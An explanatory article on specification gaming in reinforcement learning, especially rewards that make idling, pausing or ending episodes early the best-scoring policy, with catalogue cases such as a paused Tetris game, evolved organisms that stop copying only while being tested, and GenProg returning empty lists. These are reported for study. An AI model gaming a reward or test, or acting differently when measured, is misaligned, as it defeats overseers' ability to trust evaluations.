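# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning: how reward functions that pay for inaction train inactive agents

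## What is specification gaming, and when does doing nothing count as it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Specification gaming happens when the program raises the score in a way that misses the score's purpose. For example, an engineer might give a delivery robot 10 points for each parcel that reaches a customer's door and deduct 100 for each collision. Early in training, the robot hits something on, say, one trip in five and delivers on the other four. Over five trips it gains 40 points and loses 100, an average of −12 per trip. A robot that never leaves the kerb does better, with a score of zero. Training pushes the robot towards whatever scores better, so after enough trips it stays parked, which avoids collisions but delivers no parcels.

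### The basic vocabulary

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The program that steers the robot is the agent, and the street, the pedestrians and the parcel belong to its environment. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The robot usually gets only an observation from its sensors, which is a partial description of the state. At each step the agent picks an action from its action space, the set of available moves, which for the robot might be forward, back, left, right and stay. The policy is the rule it uses to pick. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

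After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the ways a run can turn out. Designers often add a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10-point delivery 100 steps ahead counts for about 3.7 points, while a 100-point crash penalty five steps ahead still counts for about 95. The robot risks a crash as soon as it pulls out but earns the delivery reward only at the end, so discounting already favours staying at the kerb.

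An episode is one run, here one attempted delivery. Termination is when a decisive event ends the episode, and most episodes also have a time limit. According to *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), ending the episode at every collision is standard practice in training robots to navigate. The simulated robot in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) gains 5 points for reaching its goal and loses 5 in a collision. The episode ends at either event or after 180 steps. The robot also loses 0.01 points per step, and other reward terms cover progress, backward motion and abrupt turning. A robot that stood still for a full episode, and that nobody walked into, would lose 1.8 points before discounting, less than the 5 it would lose in a crash. Standing still is penalized even less in *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional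 Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023), where the robot gets 200 points for reaching the goal, minus 20 for a collision, and 0 if 500 steps pass with neither.

The policy that takes no action towards the task is the null policy, and an agent that follows it is a do-nothing agent.

### Gaming, hacking and incompetence

Specification gaming is commonly defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. For the delivery robot, the literal specification is the table of points and the intended outcome is parcels at doors. The points are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the engineer wants. Most of the post's examples involve active agents, such as a boat that circles for points instead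 of finishing its race, but the definition does not require movement. The post also uses "task specification" to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. Under that usage, a time limit that lets a robot idle without penalty is part of the specification.

Writers often use "reward hacking" as a synonym for specification gaming. When they distinguish the two, specification gaming is the general failure, while reward hacking, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) explains it, emphasises exploiting the reward signal or the grading mechanism. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and studies specification gaming in models already in use. A post titled *confusion around the term reward hacking* criticises the phrase for covering two separate things: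 training that reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, and a model cheating on a task described to it, which the post calls task gaming. A model can engage in task gaming without a faulty training reward, so catching it cheating on a test does not establish that its training reward was wrong.

Gaming also differs from incompetence, in which an agent does badly on both the proxy reward and the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of gaming, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes an agent that does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

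*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's signal, with some extra guidance towards the dirt, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24, having covered two dirty cells and delivered no dirt to the bin.

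Twenty of the 25 cells are clean at the start, so a robot that never moved would finish with a reading of 20. Only the gain over 20 is evidence of competence, and that gain is small. It is two points by the paper's running total and three by its final reading. Osei trained the robot on changes in the reading, so it got no reward for standing still. If the reward had been the reading itself, most of it would have been for floor that was already clean.

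*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for how badly the agent does on the true objective, because an agent that falls a little short of the best possible result has not necessarily hacked anything. It also requires the reward to be a reasonable proxy for that objective. A delivery robot that makes no deliveries is below any sensible threshold, but the proxy requirement is harder to apply. One of the two reward functions in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) gives 0.1 for every time step and subtracts 10 for a collision, with no term for reaching a destination. A robot that was able to stand still could collect the full reward by doing so. If somebody wanted that robot to get anywhere, the reward could be described as a bad proxy for travel or as no proxy at all, and the idle robot is a reward hacker under this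 definition only if the first description is right. The wider definition of specification gaming does not depend on which description is right.

Krakovna and colleagues look at gaming from two perspectives. For someone developing learning algorithms, it is a good sign because it shows that the algorithm can reach a high reward. For someone who wants parcels delivered, it is a problem, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute that problem to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. Both views apply to the parked robot if parking really is the highest-scoring policy, because the algorithm then did its job with points that the engineer had set wrongly.

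Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to the terms "hacking" and "gaming" because they unfairly blame an agent for correctly optimising a flawed function. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, make much the same point about agents trained on the score of the dungeon game NetHack. Many of these agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of working towards the end of the game, and they had no information that this was unwelcome. The terms remain in use, and they do little harm as long as nobody reads a motive into them.

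### Why an agent has no laziness of its own

An idle reinforcement learning agent is usually not resting or saving effort, as an idle person might be. Animals avoid needless movement because it burns food they have to replace, but the usual agent has no such reason to stay still. A program of this kind typically stores the robot's five actions as positions in a list, so "forward" might be [1,0,0,0,0] and "stay" [0,0,0,0,1]. Nothing in the code marks "stay" as rest. The network does the same amount of computation whichever action it outputs, and a step spent staying gives it no chance to recover or plan. An engineer could swap the codes for "stay" and "left" before training, and the learning algorithm would treat them exactly as before.

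Trained agents often make the opposite mistake and act when they don't need to. An early DeepMind agent that learned the Atari game Breakout from the screen kept jerking its paddle back and forth while the ball was nowhere near. The movement didn't reduce its reward, so training didn't discourage it. Needless movement drains a physical robot's battery, but the drain affects what the robot learns only if the designer includes it in the reward or lets a flat battery end the episode.

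An agent's reward can cause it to stay inactive. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) adds up several penalties, including one for departing from a desired speed, and warns that giving speed too little weight can leave the vehicle standing still. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot waited until the last moment and then ran for its target. Its main reward came only at the end of the episode, and the penalties along the way were larger while it walked. Discounting made late penalties weigh less than early ones, so the robot reduced its total penalty by waiting. The researchers added a small penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

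The rules of the episode also determine how long an agent can stay idle and how much reward it has earned when time runs out. *X-NavDP* (2026) uses both the reward and the rules to discourage idling, penalising a robot that covers less than 0.2 metres in six seconds and ending the episode after 12 seconds of immobility. The learning process alone can also produce an idle agent, even when the reward favours doing the task.

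### Three routes to a parked robot

Sometimes the null policy is optimal under the proxy. Suppose the street is so crowded that even a perfectly trained robot would hit something on one trip in five. Driving then averages minus 12 points and parking averages zero, so parking is the best policy under the engineer's table of points, and more training won't change that. This is specification gaming in the strict sense, because the robot satisfies the literal specification without delivering any parcels.

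Now suppose a skilled robot would crash on one trip in a hundred, as on an ordinary street. Skilled driving averages 8.9 points a trip, so the same table now ranks delivery well above parking. The robot may still park. While it drives badly, driving a little more means crashing a little more, and it would have to improve a good deal before driving scored higher than parking. Parking is then a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it, although a quite different policy would score higher. Knox and colleagues discuss this danger for self-driving cars, where a heavy collision penalty can leave the learner in a "local optimum of not moving". They do not accept this as a reason to penalize crashes less. They suggest that a designer can start from a better policy or add explicit, temporary shaping, meaning intermediate rewards that make a task easier to learn. The robot in this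 case has failed to learn what even the literal specification rewards, since it scores zero where 8.9 was available. An engineer who mistakes this failure of learning for gaming may try to fix a reward function that was sound.

A parked robot can also pass a test that doesn't measure whether the task got done. Suppose a city licenses delivery robots by counting their collisions each month. The parked robot has none, so it meets the literal specification of the licence but not its purpose. This too is specification gaming, in this case of the test, whatever the training reward was. Some narrower definitions would exclude it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* defines task gaming as involving a metric that the model is aware of, and the robot has no information about licences. The definition from Krakovna and colleagues refers only to behaviour and outcome, so it doesn't require awareness.

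A single robot can fit two of these descriptions. If it is stuck in a local optimum of its training reward but easily passes the licensing test, it is gaming the test but has merely failed to learn from the reward. Whether idleness counts as gaming therefore depends on which score we mean.

Whether inaction counts as specification gaming also depends on the intended outcome, because sometimes the designer should want a robot to stay parked. Human drivers sometimes refuse to set out in severe weather, and a delivery robot that waits out a blizzard isn't gaming its specification either. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and found that seven of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

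A parked robot looks the same whether the reward favours parking or the learning failed, but comparing the returns of different behaviours can show which it is. Knox and colleagues recommend taking a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the run with the unwanted behaviour earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. For the delivery robot, this means comparing a parked episode with many careful drives, because one lucky trip is poor evidence of the average return. If the drives earn more, the reward is sound and the learning went wrong. If parking earns more, the reward may be at fault, but the evidence is only as good as the driving. A test driver who crashes on one trip in five would make parking look optimal even on a street where a better driver earns 8.9.

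## What do the catalogues of specification gaming record?

The parked delivery robot is an invented case. People who write about specification gaming have taken most of their real cases from two collections published within weeks of each other in 2018. Both include programs that scored well by doing nothing, but there are only a few, and most come from simulated evolution or plain search rather than reinforcement learning.

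### Who collected the examples

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, first author of the DeepMind post that defined specification gaming, published a master list of examples that combined smaller lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. The list was a spreadsheet that gave a short description and the original source for each example, and anyone could submit more through a form. It started with 30 examples, and submissions added another 20. In April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, saved in April 2024 has 62 entries, none with a source later than 2021.

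The list doubled in two years and then almost stopped growing. Agents probably didn't stop gaming their rewards in 2021, and since late 2024 researchers have publicised many cases involving language models. The length of the list mostly reflects how much effort people put into reporting and collecting examples.

Krakovna checks each submission against the definition. The behaviour has to be clearly a hack, not just a poor or surprising solution. Entries also seem to be removed from the list. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), an article about the list, described a skin-cancer classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, and the 2024 copy has no such entry. The boundary is unclear because Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum and concede that nobody has an objective way to tell the good ones from the undesirable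 ones. At the good end they put Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game.

The list excludes solutions that are merely poor, which rules out some idle agents. A robot that stays parked because it never learned to drive well does not qualify, however often this happens in practice.

The other collection is a 2018 paper by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which gathers stories from people who breed programs, simulated creatures or robot controllers on a computer. Researchers in this field usually write a fitness function, which scores each candidate. The best candidates get more offspring, with random mutations, and the process repeats over many generations. A fitness function plays the same role as a reward in reinforcement learning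 and can go wrong in the same way. The organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everybody behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories are first-hand.

Not all 32 are about gaming. Lehman and colleagues sorted them into four groups. Two cover badly specified fitness functions and exploited bugs, and the other two cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected and results that resemble biology. The collection also overlaps with Krakovna's list. Fourteen of the list's 62 entries cite the paper by Lehman and colleagues as their source, so adding the two totals would count some stories twice.

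### Sorting the 62 entries

Nearly every entry describes a policy that scores at least as well on the proxy as the intended policy and is easier to find or carry out. The table sorts the entries by the main trick in each description.

| Kind of cheap optimum | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 4 | A program pauses Tetris indefinitely; a sorting program returns an empty list |
| Early termination | 4 | An agent dies at the end of level 1 of Road Runner and so avoids losing in level 2 |
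| Endless loops | 8 | A soccer robot vibrates against the ball because it earns reward for touching it |
| Fooling the sensor or judge | 10 | A robot vacuum cleaner drives backwards because its bumper sensors are on the front |
| Bugs in a simulator or game | 17 | Simulated creatures clap their body parts together and gain free energy |
| Other loopholes | 19 | Creatures bred for speed grow very tall and fall over |

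Another reader would group some of these entries differently. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, one agent used a bug to stay in a treasure room and collect points without limit, which fits both the loop group and the bug group. Bugs would still be the largest group whose entries share a mechanism. In a typical case from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. Good solutions appeared suspiciously fast. Some of them applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

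Early termination is close to inaction, because both can stop an agent from losing points or games it would otherwise lose. One example comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their model of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

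Four of the 62 entries, about 6%, are clear cases of inaction: the Tetris pause, a Go program that passes, digital organisms that "play dead" and the sorting program. Two more are borderline. In one, a program output nothing, but only after deleting the file with the correct answers. In the other, a species in an artificial-life simulation hardly moved, because giving birth used no energy and the parents could eat their young. Including both raises the share to about 10%. The count also depends on whose inaction we mean. In another entry, a program called Eurisko won a naval war game two years running, in part with a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The ships did nothing, but Eurisko did carry out its task, which was to design a fleet.

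Only the Go entry comes from reinforcement learning. It reports that a reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move. The description is one sentence long, cites slides from a 2019 talk, and doesn't explain how the game was scored. The other three entries are much better documented.

### The program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy presented a program that taught itself to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. He presented it at SIGBOVIK, a conference held every 1 April that features a good deal of spoof research, but Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros* noted that Murphy was clear his own work was real.

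This program inferred its objective from a short recording of Murphy playing a game, instead of using a reward function written by hand. It searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to go up as he played. It compared groups of these values the way we compare numbers digit by digit, with the first value counting most, and treated any rise as progress. To choose its moves, it considered bursts of button presses lasting a sixth of a second, simulated 40 possible futures after each one in an emulator, and played the burst with the best prospects.

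Murphy tuned his program on Super Mario Bros., where it worked well, and then used the same settings on other games. In Tetris, the player has to pack falling blocks into complete rows. Placing a block immediately earns a few points, which is probably why the program stacked blocks as soon as it could and packed them worse than random play would have. It never completed a row. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

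The program could pause the game because Murphy had pressed the start button in his own recording. Pausing probably also scored a little. When the program paused another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspected that it did so because some memory values, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep rising during a pause and so look like modest progress.

Murphy had met the same problem during development. At times nearly all the futures contained no button presses, because frame counters and the music kept some values rising whatever the player did. He limited how common any one sequence of presses could become and always kept some completely random futures in the pool.

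The pauses in Bubble Bobble show that pausing can also be good play. On its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until it found a promising future. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. In Tetris, the next block would have ended the game, so pausing could not lead to better play.

The Tetris program found the pause by searching while it played, and no training had reinforced it. The case shows that doing nothing can be the best available move under a proxy, but it is little evidence of how often a learning process produces an agent that does nothing.

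### Organisms that played dead

The digital organisms in the second case are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional mutations, and compete with one another. An organism that performs certain tasks gets to run its code faster, so it also copies itself faster. Charles Ofria, who co-wrote the paper with Lehman and colleagues, was studying how such organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to keep gains in copying speed out of the experiment. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

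Copying rates stayed flat at first, then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. An organism that made no copies was no faster than its parent, so it passed the test. In the main population, where the inputs were different, it copied itself at full speed.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and afterwards half of its kind would copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its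 ancestors.

Selection is enough to explain this behavior, without assuming that the organisms planned it. The system deleted mutants that copied quickly during the test and kept the ones that happened to stop. These organisms were idle only while the system was measuring them, whereas the parked delivery robot is idle all the time, so the two cases have little in common beyond a test that inaction passes.

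### The empty list, and some other very short answers

The sorting case comes from software repair. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) described lessons from GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution. GenProg makes random changes to the code, favours the versions that pass more tests, and repeats. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program whose tests checked that the output was sorted. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

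The tests were not wrong about the empty list. A list $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is in sorted order if

$$a_i \le a_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1.$$

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so no pair is out of order and the condition holds. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input. An empty list would fail that check whenever there was anything to sort. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair.

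GenProg produced several other repairs that passed their tests by doing less. One early subject was a small web server with five tests and a security hole in its POST function, which receives data from users. None of the five tests used that function, so GenProg removed it. Adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair. In another project, the tests limited processor time to catch infinite loops, and GenProg created programs that slept forever and used no processor time. Weimer advises people who write tests for such systems to ask first whether an empty program could pass.

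Lehman and colleagues also describe a simulated creature that scored well without moving. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally a run produced a tall, static tower. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some of the next creatures were long poles with a heavy head. They scored almost ten times better without jumping, by kicking off, falling head first and swinging their feet into the air.

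Krakovna's list has an entry for the pole but not for the tower or the sleeping programs, so its four clear cases are fewer than its own sources contain.

### Four agents that stayed busy

The best-known examples of specification gaming involve very active agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect this aim. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round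 the track.

The agent in the second case controlled a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking requires the arm to grasp the block, lift it, line it up and let go. The agent instead learned to flip the red block over, which also raises its bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward didn't require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

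In the third case, the reward came from a model trained on human feedback rather than a hand-written formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) used this reward to train a simulated hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which was easier than grasping it but looked like a grasp to the human evaluator, who rewarded it.

In the oldest of the four examples, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts by falling over will hardly ever reach a distant goal by chance, so they added shaping rewards for staying upright and for getting closer. Moving away carried no penalty, and the agent learned to ride in a stable circle. Suppose that each metre gained earns one point and that a lap takes the bicycle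 10 metres nearer the goal and then 10 metres further away. Every lap earns 10 points, and the agent can keep circling indefinitely, whereas riding straight to a goal 10 metres away earns 10 points only once. The standard solution, potential-based shaping, subtracts the points gained by approaching the goal when the bicycle moves away again.

A motionless agent would have scored badly in all four of these tasks. The boat gets points only when it hits something, the block's bottom face doesn't rise by itself, and a bicycle that isn't moving falls over. The idle programs were scored differently. Ofria's test checked only for organisms that were too fast, and the sorting tests checked only for items out of order, so a program that produced nothing had no faults to detect. In Murphy's games, some of the values went up without any input from the player. This difference in scoring, more than anything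 about the learning algorithms, seems to separate the idle cases from the busy ones.

### How far to trust the collections

A well-documented entry is good evidence that a failure can happen, but not of how often it happens, because nobody recorded the runs in which nothing odd occurred. The 6% share of inaction cases therefore describes only the stories people submitted, which were ones that had surprised them. Lehman and colleagues say that most such results are never published, because researchers treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on.

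Inaction is probably more common than the list suggests. An idle agent looks like a failed training run and makes an uninteresting video, so its designer will probably adjust the reward and start again without reporting it. Inaction might still be a rare kind of gaming, and we can't tell from the list. Finding out would take a fixed set of tasks and a record of every run, which researchers have begun to produce for language models.

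The sources vary in quality too. Some entries come from peer-reviewed papers, but the backwards vacuum cleaner comes from a tweet and another entry from a comment in an online forum. Stories also change as people retell them. Lehman and colleagues give the original version of one, in which researchers studying how neural networks forget presented simulated agents with food and poison in strict alternation. The networks evolved to eat every other item without looking at it. In Krakovna's list, this became a set of networks that classify mushrooms from images. The Hackaday article describes an AI for identifying toxic mushrooms that proved unreliable in the real world, although the researchers never meant it for real mushrooms.

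People can also disagree about what the large number of examples shows. Krakovna has found that people who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole. She thinks fifty examples make this reply less convincing, because each loophole is obvious only in hindsight. Yet many of the designers in these stories did close the loophole. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs, after researchers changed the fitness function or ruled out certain behaviour.

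The repairs often took more than one attempt, as they did for Ofria, and some people gave up before finding one that worked. William Punch worked with physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this. The next run found another solution with an excellent score, but it violated a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

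## When does a reward function make inaction the best policy?

In the catalogues, programs tended to go idle where the scoring rule gave an idle program little to lose. For a reinforcement learning agent, we can write this condition down exactly. If $J$ stands for expected return, the null policy beats an attempt at the task when

$$J(\text{idle}) > J(\text{attempt}).$$

The reward function affects both sides of the inequality, and the agent's skill also affects the right-hand side. Inaction is the best policy only if the inequality holds for every way of attempting the task, including the most skilful. If it holds only for unskilled attempts, inaction is at most a local optimum.

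### What an attempt is worth

Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for a delivery and pays 0.1 points for each of the ten moves to the customer's door. The last move crosses a busy pavement, where even a perfectly trained robot has a 10% chance of crashing. There is no discounting, and a parked robot neither gains nor loses points. Write $G$ for the goal reward, $C$ for the crash penalty, $q$ for the crash risk, $n$ for the number of moves and $c$ for the cost of each. Then

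$$J(\text{attempt}) = (1-q)G - qC - nc.$$

With a crash penalty of 50, an attempt is worth 9 − 5 − 1 = 3 points, so the robot should drive. With a penalty of 100, it is worth 9 − 10 − 1 = −2, and the robot should stay parked. The break-even penalty is 80, because a 10% chance of losing 80 points is an expected loss of 8, which equals the expected delivery reward of 9 minus the 1 point deducted for moving.

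We can also hold the penalty fixed and ask how safely the robot has to drive. Setting the expression to zero and solving for the crash risk gives

$$q^{*} = \frac{G - nc}{G + C},$$

which is 15% for a penalty of 50 and about 8.2% for a penalty of 100. An engineer who chooses 100 has in effect ordered the robot to drive only where it can keep the risk below 8.2%. That is a reasonable order if a crash really does ten times as much harm as a delivery does good, and then the parked robot isn't gaming anything. It is a mistake if the engineer chose 100 because it looked suitably severe.

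Doubling every value in the points table would double both returns and leave the decision unchanged, so only the ratios matter. The inequality also assumes that waiting carries no penalty, which is why its idle side is zero. This assumption is easier to overlook, and quite small changes to it can reverse the result.

### A small payment for every step

Designers often pay a robot a little for each step on which it has not fallen over or crashed. Suppose the delivery robot gets such a survival bonus, $b$ points per step, and that an episode lasts at most 200 steps. An attempt is over after ten steps and collects $10b$. A parked robot collects $200b$. At the milder crash penalty of 50, idling wins when

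$$200b > 3 + 10b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad b > \frac{3}{190} \approx 0.016.$$

A bonus of less than a five-hundredth of the delivery reward is therefore enough to keep the robot at the kerb. The threshold also depends on the time limit, which few people would think of as part of the reward. With a limit of 1,000 steps, idling earns more than delivering once the bonus exceeds about 0.003.

The same calculation works for a negative bonus, which penalizes the robot for each time step. At a crash penalty of 100, parking beat driving by 2 points. A time penalty of slightly more than 0.01 per step makes driving the better policy, because the parked robot incurs it 200 times and the driving robot only ten times.

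### When the cheapest course is to end the episode

A time penalty can also cause the opposite problem. Suppose there is now no risk of a crash, the goal is worth 5 points, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The ten-step route to the goal has a return of 5 − 10 = −5. A pit one step from the start ends the episode, so falling into it has a return of −1. The best policy is to go straight into the pit. The robot moves, but it delivers no more than a parked one. The engineer could restore the intended ranking by making the goal worth more than 9 points or by adding a penalty of more than 4 points for falling into the pit.

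Changing the reward per step, and nothing else, can make any of three policies the best:

| Reward per step | Pit, 1 step | Goal, 10 steps | Idling, 200 steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −5 | −200 | Pit |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Goal |
| +1 | 1 | 15 | 200 | Idling |

The goal comes out best only if the reward per step lies between about −0.56 and +0.03.

Each row of the table adds a constant 1 point per step to the row above it. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies when every episode has the same length. A constant $k$ added to each of $T$ steps raises every policy's return by $kT$, or by $k(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})$ with discounting. Suppose the robot in the table had to stay in the pit or at the goal until step 200 and kept receiving the per-step reward there. Reaching the goal would then be the best policy in every row. In the top row it would return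 −195, compared with −200 for the pit or idling, and in the bottom row it would return 205, compared with 200.

When a policy can influence the length of the episode, the constant adds $k$ times the expected length instead. Whatever happens in the episode, a positive constant then creates an incentive to prolong it, called survival bias, and a negative constant creates an incentive to end it, called termination bias. Both biases arise because most software stops counting reward when the episode ends. This amounts to a reward of zero for every later step, so ending the episode helps an agent that has been losing a point per step and hurts one that has been gaining a point.

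### Evidence from agents that imitate experts

Some of the clearest experiments on these biases come from adversarial imitation learning, in which nobody writes the reward by hand. A network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward when its actions look more like the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an action came from the expert, two common formulas for the reward are $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$. Both rise with $D$, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive.

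*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a world of three states to show that the positive formula can score a policy that turns back halfway above one that copies the expert exactly. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward step almost no reward because the expert never takes it. By the paper's calculation, each step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal earns 0.477. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns about 0.77 in total and the detour about 1.06.

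Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much of an agent's success could come from the sign of the reward alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, and replaced the discriminator with one that output 0.5 for everything. The agent saw no demonstrations and got the same positive reward at every step, yet it scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. In the standard version of Hopper, staying upright earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would also score about 1,000, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the agent learned to hop.

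With the positive formula, an agent failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as fast as possible. It failed despite having 600 demonstrations from people wearing virtual-reality headsets. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for being in it. If the experts finish quickly, the discriminator judges the finished state to be expert-like and gives it a positive reward, so finishing no longer means giving up reward. With this change, the agent learned both tasks quickly.

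A second study worked out how general the looping problem is. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagined a perfect discriminator that pays $R$ for every expert action and nothing for any other. One agent follows the expert to the end. Another follows the expert until one step before the end and then alternates forever between a wrong action, which pays nothing, and a right one, which pays $R$. The two agents differ only in what comes after the second-to-last step. Relative to that point, the first agent gets a single $R$, and the second gets

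$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R.$$

The endless loop is at least as good as the final step that completes the task when $\gamma \geq 1-\gamma^2$, or when the discount factor is about 0.618 or more. Designers usually choose values close to 1. At 0.99, the loop is worth nearly 50 times as much as the final step. The length of the route to the goal does not affect this comparison.

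Jena and colleagues then trained agents in five small grid worlds. In two of them, an episode could end early only when the agent reached the goal. In the other three, it also ended when the agent made a mistake, such as opening the wrong door or stepping in lava. With positive rewards, agents stayed in the world and did not complete the task. With negative rewards, they did well in the two simpler worlds. They learned the task there even when the discriminator was fixed at 0.5, since reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode early. In the other three worlds, negative rewards led to poor policies because mistakes also ended the episode and stopped the penalties.

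The method of Kostrikov and colleagues also did poorly in the worlds with several exits. Jena and colleagues had suspected it would, because the method learns one reward for the finished state and doesn't separate finishing well from finishing badly. However, they tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original, and averaged over only three runs. Jena and colleagues propose a "neutral" reward instead, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. With a perfect discriminator, the penalty for each wrong action would equal the reward for a right one, so neither looping nor leaving early could beat the expert's route.

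Real discriminators are imperfect, which matters most at the start of training. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so the neutral formula gives it mostly negative rewards, and the agent learns to end episodes early before it learns anything else. Results from *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) fit this account. Wang compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with returns normalised so that the expert scores about 1. On three tasks in which a robot has to keep moving without falling, the positive formula scored between 1.0 and 1.1, while the neutral and negative formulas both scored about zero.

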